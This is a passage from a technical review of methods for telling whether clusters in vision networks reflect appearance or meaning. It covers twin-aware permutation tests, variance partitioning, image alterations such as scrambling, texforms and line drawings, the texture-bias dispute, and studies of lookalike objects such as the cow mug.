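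The pairs of similar pictures, which the researchers call twins, strongly affected the results. An ordinary permutation test shuffles every picture separately, so it treats two nearly identical hats as independent evidence. When the researchers ran this test on a second set of clusters, six semantic categories matched a cluster. When they repeated it with twins kept together, so that each set of twins counted as one object, only one category did.

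The researchers also "pruned" the categories for the classifiers. No two pictures in a pruned semantic category shared a shape or low-level category, and no two pictures in a pruned visual category shared a semantic category, so a pruned "round" category could include only one face. No pruned category contained twins. To measure chance performance, the researchers built random categories of the same size under the same restrictions.

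The table shows how many categories passed each test. The clustering results include a correction for multiple tests, and the classifier results do not.

| Test | Semantic (of 11) | Shape (of 15) | Low-level (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters, pictures shuffled separately | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Clusters, twins shuffled together | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Classifiers, full categories | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| Classifiers, pruned categories | 3 | 5 | 6 |

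Baldassi and colleagues conclude that visual similarity explains the neurons' responses better than meaning does. The pruned classifiers support this most clearly for low-level properties, where six of eight categories passed. The difference between shape and meaning is small, since five of 15 shape categories passed and three of 11 semantic ones did. Only "round" remained significant after correction, though pruning also leaves fewer pictures in each category, which makes real effects harder to detect. The case for shape over meaning therefore depends more on the clusters, in which faces were grouped with other round things.

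Four-limbed animals were the only semantic category that passed both the stricter clustering test and the pruned classifier test. Even this result may not be semantic, because their cluster also included four-legged grand pianos and four-wheeled cars. The animals, pianos and cars may share a shape that the model did not capture.

The design of the comparison could also have favoured the visual explanation. The shape categories came from the same algorithm as the neural clusters, and the researchers chose their number to match. People defined the semantic categories, and the monkeys may not have recognised some of them, such as musical instruments, as categories. The sample also contained no neurons sharply tuned to faces, so it was very unlikely to produce a cluster containing only faces.

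However, the earlier study of 674 cells used colour pictures, and the researchers suggest that the pink and brown hues of skin and fur could have helped to separate animate from inanimate things. Their own pictures were greyscale, so colour cannot explain their results.

The treatment of twins also applies to artificial networks. If a test shuffles each THINGS photograph separately, it treats the 12 photographs of ferns as 12 independent cases. A category such as "plant" can then pass the test because the network groups ferns with ferns and lawns with lawns, even if it doesn't place ferns near lawns. Keeping photographs of the same kind of object together during shuffling avoids this.

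### Variance partitioning

Matched groups work well for a single cluster. For a graded dimension, the researcher can instead try to predict every image's loading from its visual and semantic properties. The same method works for an ordinary cluster if each image's distance from the cluster's centre replaces the loading.

The researcher fits three regressions, one with visual predictors, one with semantic predictors and one with both. Each gives an *R*², the share of the variance in the loadings that the predictors explain. Suppose the results are 0.30 for visual predictors, 0.40 for semantic predictors and 0.45 for both together. Then

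unique visual = *R*²(both) − *R*²(semantic) = 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05

unique semantic = *R*²(both) − *R*²(visual) = 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15

shared = 0.45 − 0.05 − 0.15 = 0.25

Neither set explains the remaining 0.55 of the variance. A set's *unique variance* is the additional variance it explains when added to a regression that already contains the other set. Dividing the variance this way is called *variance partitioning*.

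More than half of the explained variance in this example is shared, and it can't be divided between appearance and meaning because the two change together. If a green fern has a high loading and a grey wrench has a low one, the difference fits greenness and plants equally well. The unique shares come only from images that separate the two, such as the green cloth and the bare oak. Splitting the shared part equally, or in proportion to the unique parts, would add an assumption that can't be tested with these images.

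The unique shares also depend on the quality of the predictors. With one predictor of each kind, the combined *R*² follows from three correlations:

*R*²(both) = (*r*ᵥ² + *r*ₛ² − 2*r*ᵥ*r*ₛ*r*ᵥₛ) / (1 − *r*ᵥₛ²)

where *r*ᵥ and *r*ₛ are the correlations of the visual and semantic predictors with the loadings, and *r*ᵥₛ is their correlation with each other.

Suppose a dimension's loadings depend entirely on greenness, and greenness correlates at 0.6 with whether an image shows a plant. With a perfect measure of greenness, the visual predictor explains all the variance and the unique semantic share is zero. But suppose the researcher's colour descriptor correlates at only 0.7 with greenness, and its errors are unrelated to whether an image shows a plant. Its correlation with plants is then 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The visual *R*² is 0.49, the semantic *R*² is 0.36, and the formula gives a combined *R*²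 of 0.60. The unique semantic share is now 0.60 − 0.49 = 0.11, even though the dimension relates to plants only through their colour.

A weak set of descriptors therefore inflates the other set's share. This could account for most of the unique semantic share of 0.15 in the first example. The reverse happens when the semantic predictors are too coarse. If the only label is "plant" and the network distinguishes ferns from mosses, the analysis will attribute that distinction to visual descriptors that capture it. Testing stronger visual descriptors, especially for shape, would show how much of the unique semantic share remains.

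Large sets of predictors have a different advantage. Adding a predictor to a regression never lowers *R*² on the images used to fit it, even if the predictor is pure noise. With 700 texture statistics and a few labels, texture could appear to explain loadings it has no relation to. Calculating *R*² on images not used in the fit corrects for this.

### Unique variance in the human visual cortex

Neuroscientists have used variance partitioning to find out what different parts of the visual system represent. Dwivedi, Bonner and colleagues (2021), in *Unveiling functions of the visual cortex using task-specific deep neural networks*, compared brain scans of 16 people viewing 50 photographs of indoor scenes with the activations of 18 artificial networks given the same photographs. The networks were trained on the same images, and the parts that the researchers analysed had the same architecture,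 but each network had learned a different task.

The researchers divided the tasks into three groups. The 2D tasks, such as detecting edges and removing noise, concern the flat image. The 3D tasks include estimating depth and surface orientation. The semantic tasks are classifying objects or scenes and labeling parts of an image by the kind of object they belong to.

For each brain region and each network, the researchers measured how different the responses to every pair of photographs were, which gives 1,225 values. They averaged these values over the networks in each group and used the three averages to predict the values for a region. Three predictors can form seven combinations, so this took seven regressions. The unique variance of the 2D networks, for example, is

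*R*²(2D, 3D, semantic) − *R*²(3D, semantic)

The 2D networks explained the most unique variance in early visual regions, including parts of the primary visual cortex. The semantic networks explained the most in later regions on the underside of the brain, and the 3D networks explained the most in two regions nearer the top. In three other regions, both the 3D and semantic networks explained significant unique variance.

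To test significance, the researchers shuffled the photographs 10,000 times and recalculated the results. Each photograph contributes to 49 of the 1,225 values, so the values are not independent and shuffling them instead would be a mistake. The same applies to tests of whether similarities between images in an artificial network follow appearance or meaning.

Dwivedi and colleagues also ran the analysis with the three individual networks that best predicted each region. They warn that when two of the three come from the same task group, their predictions overlap, which raises the shared variance and leaves each network with less unique variance. In one region, two semantic networks each explained less unique variance than a single 3D network, but because of this overlap the researchers did not conclude that the region mainly represents 3D structure. Entering CIELAB and RGB colours as separate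 predictors could make colour look unimportant in the same way. Treating them as one set would avoid the problem.

The choice of predictors greatly affects the results for the parahippocampal place area (PPA), a brain region that responds strongly to scenes. One 3D network, trained to find locally important points on surfaces, explained significant unique variance there, but the average of all the 3D networks did not. The researchers suggest that including networks with little relation to the region diluted the contribution of the one that predicted it well. The weaker 3D predictor then makes the PPA appear purely semantic.

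The groups are labelled by the tasks their networks learned, and these labels don't cover everything the networks represent. A network trained to classify scenes may also represent colours and edges that help it do so. Its unique variance may therefore come partly from visual features that the 2D networks lack, which makes that variance weaker evidence of semantic content than the unique variance of a predictor made from words.

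The best three networks explained more than 60 per cent of the explainable variance in nine of the 15 brain regions studied. Explainable variance is an estimate of how much anyone could predict given the noise in brain scans. The share of total variance explained was often small, with a median of about 0.04. Most artificial networks give the same activations every time they process an image, so measurement noise cannot explain a shortfall in predicting them. If visual and semantic predictors together explain only 45 per cent of the variance in a dimension of such a network, something is missing from the predictors or from the form of the regression.

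### Scenes selected by their image properties

Researchers can also reduce the overlap by choosing images for their low-level properties instead of their categories. Images chosen by category, such as kitchens, beaches and forests, also differ in their typical appearance. *A data driven approach to understanding the organization of high-level visual cortex* started with more than 100,000 photographs of scenes and ignored their categories. It described each photograph with 512 numbers, which measure the strength of different orientations and spatial frequencies in 16 parts of the image. The researchers reduced these to 20 components, formed ten clusters with *k*-means and kept the 24 photographs closest to the centre of each cluster.

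One cluster contained both outdoor scenes and rooms, but its photographs shared a strong horizontal structure across the middle, often a horizon. When people viewed the photographs in a brain scanner, the clusters evoked distinct patterns of activity in the PPA and one other scene-selective region, but not in a third.

Because the objects also differed between clusters, these distinct patterns don't by themselves show that the regions respond to image properties. The researchers therefore tested whether similarity in image properties or similarity in objects predicted how similar the brain's responses to different clusters were. In the PPA, the correlation was 0.44 for image properties, which was significant, and 0.28 for objects, measured by how much of each photograph they covered, which was not. But the two correlations may not differ significantly from each other, and each rests on only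 45 pairs of clusters.

The researchers also asked people to sort the photographs into stacks by perceived similarity. The sorting correlated at 0.30 with image properties and at 0.69 with the objects, and these two predictors correlated at 0.29 with each other. The formula above gives approximate variance shares from these three correlations.

| What the predictors explain | Unique to image properties | Unique to objects | Shared |
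|---|---|---|---|
| Responses of the PPA | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| People's sorting | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

The same photographs and predictors lead to opposite conclusions about the brain region and people's judgments. The study's own partial correlations, which test each predictor while controlling for the other, support the conclusion about people's sorting judgments. They were 0.66 for objects and a nonsignificant 0.14 for image properties.

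This contrast makes the result for the PPA more convincing. The object labels predicted the sorting well, so they were probably not just poor labels. They could still miss meanings that affect the PPA, such as what a room is for. The selection of photographs may also have favoured image properties, because the photographs were chosen to be far apart in those properties. Researchers studying an artificial network could use the same design and add a second set of photographs chosen to be far apart in meaning. If image properties predict the network's similarities better than object labels do in both sets, the selection is unlikely to be the reason.

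### Predicting dimensions from words and from image statistics

Mahner, Lam and colleagues checked the labels that people had given to the dimensions of 162 networks. They predicted the loadings on each dimension from semantic and from visual predictors in separate regressions. The semantic predictors were BERT embeddings of the category names and, separately, the categories' positions in WordNet. The visual predictors were 18 image statistics covering luminance, contrast, edges, colour and spatial frequency. They also tried the first-layer activations of an untrained network as visual predictors.

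They calculated *R*² on held-out categories, keeping all 12 photographs of each category together. Otherwise, a regression on image statistics could have learned how ferns typically look and what loading they typically have, then recognized the ferns in the test set by their appearance. It would have appeared to predict a semantic dimension from appearance alone. With all the ferns held out, the regression can use only relationships between image statistics and loadings that hold across different kinds of object.

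The researchers then measured how well these *R*² values identified the dimensions that people had labelled semantic or visual. They used the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen dimension with the label has a higher value than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

For dimensions labelled "semantic" or "both", the AUC was 0.79 with BERT and 0.82 with WordNet, while the visual predictors were at chance. For those labelled "visual" or "both", it was 0.73 with the image statistics and 0.75 with the untrained network, while the semantic predictors were at chance. The human labels therefore correspond to properties that a program can measure independently. If people had called dimensions semantic merely because the images looked alike, the image statistics should have predicted that label better than chance.

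Subtracting the visual *R*² from the semantic *R*² gave the highest AUC, 0.90, for separating dimensions labelled purely semantic from those labelled purely visual. It works well partly because subtraction cancels the shared variance. In the invented example, the difference between the *R*² values (0.40 − 0.30) and the difference between the unique shares (0.15 − 0.05) are both 0.10. A dimension for green plants might have a high *R*² with both sets of predictors, and the difference would show which set explains more on its own.

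The figure of 0.90 excludes dimensions labelled "both" or "neither", so it is probably too high for a dimension picked at random. The cancellation is also only approximate here, because the two regressions predicted different things. The semantic predictors don't vary within a category, so the researchers used them to predict each category's average loading, but they used the visual predictors to predict the loading of each photograph. Averaging 12 photographs removes much of the variation between them, which generally makes the averages easier to predict. A semantic *R*² of 0.4 and a visual *R*² of 0.3 would therefore not mean that the dimension is more semantic than visual. The difference is useful for ranking dimensions, but a difference of zero doesn't mark the boundary between semantic and visual ones.

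The regressions, which use no human labels, also support the finding that widely shared dimensions tend to be semantic. Across all 8,100 dimensions, recurrence in other networks correlated with the semantic *R*² at 0.62 for BERT and 0.68 for WordNet, while its correlation with the visual *R*² was about zero. Comparing dimensions with each other avoids the problem of unequal targets, because every dimension has the same targets.

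A claim about the overall balance between visual and semantic structure in a network is harder to check. For example, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues concluded from labelled dimensions that visual properties are more prominent in VGG-16 than in human judgments. Counting the dimensions with a higher visual than semantic *R*² could confirm this only if both sets of predictors had the same target. Averaging the image statistics over each category would give them the same target, but it would discard differences between photographs of the same object, such as lighting and background, which a visual dimension may depend on. Written descriptions of the individual photographs would keep those differences, but they would have to leave out words for colour and texture to keep visual information out of the semantic predictors.

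## Altering the images to see what holds a cluster together

If appearance and subject always occur together in a collection, altering the images can separate them, but no statistic can. The researcher changes one property of an image, leaves the others unchanged, and checks whether the network still places the image in the same cluster.

### The retention rate

The clusters have to stay fixed during this test, because clustering the altered images from scratch could produce new groups, such as one for greyscale pictures. With *k*-means, the researcher can assign the altered images to the existing centres after the same pooling and normalisation as the originals. HDBSCAN has no centres, so it needs another rule, such as assigning an altered image to the cluster that contains most of its nearest neighbours among the originals. The image's own original must not count as one of these neighbours.

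The *retention rate*, *R*, is the share of a cluster's members that remain in it after the alteration. Its baseline, *B*, is the share of non-members that land in the cluster after the same alteration. Suppose 30 of the 40 members of a cluster stay after conversion to greyscale, and 30 also stay after heavy blurring. The retention rate is 0.75 both times. But only 2 per cent of non-members land in the cluster when they lose their colour, while 60 per cent do when they are blurry. The second result means little, because the cluster attracts blurry pictures of anything. The corrected rate

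(*R* − *B*) / (1 − *B*)

is 0 if members do no better than non-members and 1 if all members stay. Here it is 0.74 for greyscale and 0.38 for blurring.

With only 40 members, a measured retention rate of 0.75 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.60 to 0.86. Members near the edge of a cluster may also leave after any change, however small. Shifting every image by a few pixels gives a rough estimate of how many do. Recording each image's distance from the cluster's centre shows whether it moved far or barely crossed the border.

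When an altered image stays in its cluster, the result is usually easier to interpret than when it leaves. If a picture of a fern stays with the green plants after the researcher removes its colour, colour wasn't necessary for membership. If it leaves, the cluster may depend on green, or the altered image may have been odd in some other way. Staying can also mislead. If either green or a leafy texture is enough for membership, the fern will stay when only one is removed, so the researcher should also remove both together. The researcher can also add a property to images outside the cluster. If tinting pictures of wrenches green brings them into the cluster, greenness is sufficient for membership.

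### What each alteration predicts

The table lists common alterations and what should happen to a cluster's members.

| Alteration | Keeps | Removes | If the cluster is low-level | If the cluster is semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Brightness, texture, shape, subject | Hue and saturation | Colour clusters lose members, texture clusters keep them | Members stay |
| Low-pass filter (blurring) | Colour, broad shading, layout | Fine detail | Fine-texture clusters lose members, colour clusters keep them | Members stay while the subject is recognisable |
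| High-pass filter | Outlines, fine detail | Broad shading, colour of even areas | Colour and brightness clusters lose members, fine-texture clusters keep them | Members stay |
| Phase scrambling | Strength of each spatial frequency and orientation | Edges, shapes, subject | Clusters based on frequency or orientation keep members | Members leave |
| Patch shuffling | Colour and texture within each patch | Outline and layout | Members stay | Members leave once patches are too small to show recognisable parts |
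| Texform | Texture and coarse form | Clear contours, identity of the object | Texture clusters keep members | Members leave, except perhaps from very broad categories |
| Line drawing | Outlines | Colour, shading, most texture | Colour and texture clusters lose members | Members stay |
| New background | The object | Its surroundings | Clusters based on the background lose members | Members stay if the cluster concerns the object |
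| Lookalike object, such as a mug shaped like a cow | The look of one category | Membership of that category | It joins the things it resembles | It joins the things of its own kind |

Descriptors can confirm that an alteration removed what it was meant to remove and spared the rest.

### Scrambled images and texforms

Phase scrambling turns a photograph of a face into blotches with the same power spectrum. Coggan, Baker and Andrews (2016), in *The Role of Visual and Semantic Properties*, used it to test whether the brain's distinct responses to bottles, faces and houses depend on recognising them. They scrambled each of 105 greyscale photographs in two ways, once across the whole image (global scrambling) and once separately within each square of an 8 × 8 grid (local scrambling). Local scrambling roughly preserves where the object was.

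Twenty people viewed each image for 400 milliseconds while 64 scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. The scrambled images came first, so that nobody knew what objects to expect. The researchers then compared how similar the responses were within and between categories. The times in the table are measured from when the image appeared and are based on the 19 people with complete data.

| Images | Categories first distinct | Most distinct | Distinct until |
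|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 80 ms | 150 ms | At least 800 ms |
| Locally scrambled | 80 ms | 110 ms | 400–500 ms |
| Globally scrambled | 100 ms | 190 ms | 300 ms |

Scrambled faces and scrambled houses could evoke different responses without either response resembling the one to the intact image, so Coggan and colleagues also correlated the responses to intact and scrambled images of the same category. The responses to locally scrambled images accounted for as much of the response to intact images as the noise in the recordings allowed until about 120 milliseconds. The responses to globally scrambled images did so until about 100 milliseconds. The earliest differences between categories can therefore arise without recognition.

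Later responses evidently depend on something that scrambling destroys. That could be meaning, but the researchers point out that scrambling also destroys the combinations of orientation and frequency that make up edges. One of their results also suggests that the scrambled images affected responses for longer than the correlations imply. Classifiers trained on responses to intact images and tested on responses to locally scrambled ones, or vice versa, performed above chance for 40 per cent of the time the image was on the screen and 49 per cent of the next 400 milliseconds.

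The same distinction matters for an artificial network. Scrambled faces and scrambled houses might form two distinct clusters of their own even if none of them returned to the original face and house clusters, but only images that return count as retained. Plain backgrounds can also mislead, because global scrambling spreads the object's texture over the whole picture. A cluster based on white backgrounds would therefore lose its members and could be mistaken for a semantic one.

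Texforms preserve more of the original. *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space* describes how an algorithm synthesises them from photographs of animals and objects, keeping local texture and coarse form but losing clear contours and three-dimensional shape. People can't tell which animal or object a texform came from. Long, Yu and Konkle (2018), in *Mid-level visual features underlie the high-level categorical organization of the ventral stream*, found that texforms still evoked the large-scale organisation of the human object-recognition pathway along its entire length. The areas that responded more to animals than to inanimate objects had broadly the same arrangement for texforms as for ordinary photographs. Measures of curvature and the middle layers of a deep network predicted the response patterns well.

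This is strong evidence that a response can look categorical without depending on recognisable objects. But Kramer, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization* that people can still sort texforms into animals and objects, or into big and small things. If texforms made from a cluster of dog images stay in that cluster, the grouping probably rests on texture and coarse form, since nobody could recognise a dog in them. The same result is harder to interpret for a cluster of assorted animals, because a cluster based on the category "animal" might keep its texforms too.

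### Line drawings, and images unlike any photograph

A line drawing keeps an object's contours and discards its texture, roughly the opposite of a texform. *The representation of object drawings and sketches in deep convolutional neural networks* (Singer, Seeliger and Hebart, 2020) used 42 objects in three versions: a photograph without its background, a line drawing, and a much simplified sketch. In an online experiment, 480 people named nearly all of the photographs and drawings correctly and did only slightly worse on the sketches. VGG-16 classified the photographs well but did poorly on both the drawings and the sketches.

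For each layer, the researchers measured how dissimilar the network's activation vectors were for every pair of objects, separately for photographs, drawings and sketches. In the intermediate layers, pairs that were dissimilar as photographs tended to be dissimilar as drawings too. This agreement dropped sharply after the fourth pooling layer. The agreement between photographs and sketches changed similarly across layers but was weaker in all of them. A network can therefore misname a drawing even though its intermediate layers arrange drawings much as they arrange photographs.

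High agreement of this kind doesn't guarantee a high retention rate. Singer and colleagues compared drawings with other drawings and photographs with other photographs, but a retention test measures the distance from a drawing to a cluster of photographs. If the lack of colour and shading moves every drawing in the same direction, the drawings may all leave their clusters while keeping the same positions relative to each other. One way to allow for this is to subtract the common shift before assigning the altered images:

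*a*″ᵢ = *a*′ᵢ − *m*′ + *m*

Here *a*′ᵢ is the activation vector of altered image *i*, *m*′ is the average over all altered images in the collection, and *m* is the average over all the originals. The averages have to include non-members, because averaging only over members would move them back towards their own centre whatever the alteration had done. If members return to their cluster after this correction and non-members don't, the drawings had left the cluster mainly because of a shift common to all drawings.

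The correction works only if the shift is about the same for every image. Some altered images are so unlike the rest of the collection that they end up far from every cluster. *k*-means will still assign them to one, and the choice may be close to arbitrary. It helps to report which clusters the departing images joined. If drawings of ferns, trucks and cups all move to a cluster of diagrams and logos, their departure is weak evidence of what held the original clusters together. A drop in retention is stronger evidence if most of the other clusters in the layer keep their members under the same alteration.

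Retraining part of the network can also show whether it fails on drawings because it lacks the necessary features. The researchers froze VGG-16's layers up to the fourth pooling layer and trained the rest on about 50 drawings for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The network then named the drawings about as well as the photographs, though it still did poorly on the sketches. Its middle layers must therefore already have contained most of what it needed for the drawings.

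### The dispute over texture

Much of the interest in altered images comes from a 2019 paper by Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They combined the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of clocks, and recorded which of the two categories a convolutional network or a person chose. The networks tended to choose the texture, while people tended to choose the shape. Many researchers took this to mean that convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by texture. If that were true, clusters in late layers that appear semantic would often be texture clusters.

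Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute that reading. The textures in those images also contained colour and pieces of outline, so a "texture" choice could have been based on either. The textures covered the background as well as the object, and so took up much more area than the shape. People answered by clicking silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. More fundamentally, the experiment measured which cue prevails when two conflict. A network might prefer texture in a conflict and still recognise ordinary photographs well without it.

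So they removed one property at a time, altering 50 photographs from each of 16 categories in four ways. Shuffling the squares of a 3 × 3 grid disrupted the overall shape, and shuffling a 6 × 6 grid also disrupted local shapes, such as the parts of an object. A bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges, reduced texture. Greyscale removed colour. Twenty people viewed the images for 200 milliseconds each, and 12 networks classified the same images. The table shows *relative accuracy*, the accuracy on altered images divided by the accuracy on the originals. It resembles a retention rate for the network's final answer.

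| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| ViT | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, lost far more accuracy when local shapes in the images were disrupted than when textures were smoothed. A modern training procedure more than doubled its accuracy on the images with disrupted local shapes, so the weakness isn't built into the architecture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape. They also removed two properties at once, in case one cue was standing in for another. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower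 with only texture and very low with only colour.

The alterations were not equally strong, which complicates the comparison between columns. By the researchers' measures, the bilateral filter left about 52 per cent of the texture in a test set of 800 images, while shuffling the 6 × 6 grid left about 18 per cent of the shape. This difference in severity could explain some of the gap between 0.80 and 0.28. Human results on the same images provide a partial check. The basic ResNet-50 scored 18 points below people for texture and 49 points below them for local shape, so local shape probably does matter more to this network. But shuffling also creates false edges along the borders of the patches, which may disturb a network more than a person.

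Singer and colleagues' experiment gives the older claim some support. They tested a version of VGG-16 trained on photographs with artificially altered textures, which makes texture a poor guide to the category. This version classified drawings more accurately than the ordinary one, and its later layers arranged drawings and photographs in more similar ways. Reliance on texture, at least in that network's later layers, seems to be one reason the ordinary version handled drawings so badly.

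Part of the disagreement is about what counts as "shape" and "texture". Burgert and colleagues count a wheel rim or an eye as local shape, but the conflict images included such details in the "texture". Under either definition, a network can group pictures by small pieces of an object without representing its overall form. A researcher who calls a cluster "texture-based" should therefore specify whether that includes recognisable parts.

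The answer also varies with the type of image. When the researchers trained ResNet-50 on medical images, removing colour did the most characteristic damage, whereas for aerial images it was smoothing the texture. This makes texture a more plausible explanation for the land-use clusters that Nguyen and Kornblith found in aerial photographs, although their networks had been trained on everyday pictures.

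Patch shuffling has a weakness as a test of meaning, because people could still recognise the subjects of most shuffled photographs. They kept 97 per cent of their accuracy with the 3 × 3 grid and 76 per cent with the 6 × 6 grid. A cluster that stays together after either alteration could therefore well be semantic. Removing the subject would require smaller patches, but those would also break up coarse textures.

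### Editing one property of a photograph

Edited images that still look like ordinary photographs avoid much of this strangeness. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues made three such edits to test VGG-16. They turned a white toilet black, made a set of bottles more curved, and changed the background in a picture of a manhole. They then used their regression from the penultimate layer to estimate each edited image's loadings. Loadings on the dimensions that seemed to represent the changed properties mostly rose or fell as predicted.

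Three images are enough to show that the method is workable, but not how well it works in general. The study reports the direction of each change but no statistics over groups of images. Even a careful edit can alter more than one property. A black toilet differs from a white one in brightness and in contrast with the wall behind it, so either difference could cause a change in a "white" dimension. A proper test would repeat an edit on a hundred photographs and include control edits of the same size that leave the relevant property alone.

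Such a test would suit the supposed animal dimension of VGG-16, on which cages and mesh had high loadings. One could erase the bars from photographs of empty cages and, separately, smooth the fur of animals photographed in the open. If both changes lowered the loadings, fine repetitive texture would be the likely common factor. If smoothing the fur had no effect, the dimension might respond to animals and to the places where they are often photographed, such as cages.

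### Lookalikes and matched shapes

If a cluster holds together when its images are converted to line drawings, colour and most texture can't explain it, but shape still can. Drawings of oranges, clocks and wheels, for example, would stay in a cluster of round things. To separate shape from meaning, a researcher needs objects that look alike but belong to different categories.

*The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy* (Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) used nine sets of three pictures, one of which contained a cow, a mug and a mug shaped like a cow. The cow mug should be closer to the animals if appearance matters most, and closer to the ordinary objects if being alive matters most. The researchers expressed each prediction as a table of similarities among the 27 pictures, and the two tables were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. They compared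 both tables with how people arranged the pictures by similarity and with the last layer of each of two image classifiers.

| Source of the similarities | Correlation with appearance | Correlation with animacy |
|---|---|---|
| People's arrangements | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| VGG-19 | −0.04 | 0.73 |
| GoogLeNet | −0.01 | 0.55 |

Both networks placed the cow mug with the objects, as a semantic grouping would. In brain scans of 16 people, by contrast, appearance predicted responses in the later part of the object-recognition pathway better than animacy did, even when the participants had to say whether the picture showed a living animal.

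These results don't establish that the networks represent animacy, because a mug and a cow mug also share a material, a size and a glossy surface. The pixels of an object and its lookalike were more similar than chance would predict, but those of an animal and its lookalike were not. In both networks, the prediction based on animacy also fit better than the one based on appearance in every layer. Early layers could hardly represent whether something is alive, so some simpler difference between the photographs probably contributed. Bracci and colleagues found no positive correlation with either prediction in the primary visual cortex, which argues against a crude confound in the brain data but doesn't rule one out in the networks.

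Two later studies examined why brains and networks differ. In *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex* (Chen, Leys and colleagues, 2023), electrical recordings showed that the brain's first responses to lookalikes closely resembled its responses to animals. Signals reflecting what the objects really were came later and were weaker. In *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024) could produce the same bias in networks only by training them explicitly on animal-shaped objects. Training that favoured shape over texture did not produce it, nor did training informed by language. Which cluster a lookalike falls into therefore depends partly on whether the network was trained on lookalikes.

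Pairs of objects with the same shape, such as a coiled snake and a coiled rope, give another test for meaning. Proklova, Kaiser and Peelen, in *Disentangling Representations of Object Shape and Object Category in Human Visual Cortex*, closely matched animate and inanimate objects for shape and low-level features. Some brain regions still responded more strongly to one group than the other. This need not conflict with the result for cow mugs, because both would follow if these regions respond to features such as eyes and limbs. A cow mug has these features, and matching the overall shape may not remove them.

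*Visual anagrams*, a recent technique, come close to changing only an image's meaning. They are generated pictures that a viewer can interpret in two very different ways, for example as one thing upright and another when turned. In *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images*, Boger and Firestone (2026) used them to vary whether people perceived something animate while holding nearly all low-level features constant. They conclude that the human visual system represents animacy itself as well as the features that usually accompany it. Turning a picture upside down leaves its power spectrum and colours exactly the same, so neither can explain why it moves from an animal cluster to a furniture cluster. Shape could still explain the move, because the turned outline may resemble a different object. The test also requires the network to distinguish the two interpretations, which a network trained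 only on upright photographs may not do.

### Removing a category from the training images

The alterations so far change the images given to a trained network. In *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters*, Khosla and Wehbe (2026) instead changed what networks learned from, training them from scratch to predict how particular regions of the human brain respond to photographs. One region was the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces. They gave the networks no category labels, yet most of the units that predicted this region's responses came to detect heads.

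To measure this, they marked the parts of a separate set of images that activated each unit most. They calculated the overlap with labelled heads by dividing the area that both covered by the total area that either covered. The median overlap was about 0.13. They counted a unit as a head detector if heads were its best match and the overlap exceeded 0.04. When they retrained the network without photographs containing people, the median overlap fell to about 0.08, but 1,935 units still counted as head detectors, compared with 2,192 before. Removing photographs of animals as well gave similar results.

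The second network could not have learned heads as a category from examples, so it must pick them out using visual patterns it learned from other pictures. The researchers generated images to activate its units as strongly as possible, and these showed concentric circles. A cluster of faces from such a network would score highly for purity and look semantic to almost anyone, even though the network had not been trained on any faces.

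These patterns need not be low-level, since an arrangement of circles is closer to shape than to colour or edge density. The training signal also came from people who had seen faces all their lives. Their brains' responses to clocks and car fronts may have carried indirect information about which patterns matter for faces. A classifier trained on labelled photographs lacks this information, so removing a category from its training could have a larger effect. The test also takes a lot of computation, because it requires training a new network for every category. Retrained networks can form very different clusters, so the researcher should compare the result with networks retrained on the full set of images.

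## Inspecting cluster members by eye

Descriptors and labels can only detect properties that somebody decided to measure. Tests of colour, edges or category could all fail to distinguish a random group from a cluster of photographs that all show a reflection in a window, or a hand at the edge of the frame. A person might notice the reflection within seconds. But people also overlook shared textures, invent themes and disagree with each other, so the result depends heavily on which images they see and what they are asked to decide.

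### What people notice

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, an early method for clustering parts of images. ACE takes 50 photographs of one category, cuts each into segments at three levels of detail, feeds the segments to Inception V3 and groups them with *k*-means. When the researchers looked at the clusters for "basketball", they found that the one with the most influence on the network's answer contained players' jerseys, not the ball. They checked 50 training photographs of basketball and found a jersey in 48. Hardly anyone would have included jerseys in a list of descriptors, and the category labels don't record them.

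Comparing several clusters can also change how a rater interprets one of them. ACE found separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny sea surfaces. A person who saw only the wavy one would probably label it "sea" and call it semantic. Next to the other two, it looks more like a texture cluster, because calm sea falls in a different cluster. Ghorbani and colleagues left open whether the network represents the three surfaces differently or whether the clusters should be merged. Either way, a rater should see the neighbouring clusters before deciding what the members of one cluster have in common.

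Inspection can expose clusters that result from how the researcher prepared the images. Black borders, date stamps, watermarks and duplicate photographs are all easy to see. Other artifacts are visible only in the images as the network received them, not in the original photographs. ACE, for example, filled the space around each segment with uniform grey to reach the network's input size. Two segments with similar outlines would have similar grey surrounds, and could end up in the same cluster partly for that reason.

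### Choosing the images

Most researchers look at the members closest to a cluster's centre, or at the images with the highest loadings on a dimension. These are the clearest examples but can be a tiny minority. Mahner, Lam and colleagues showed their raters the 64 strongest of 22,248 images for each dimension, or 0.3 per cent of the collection.

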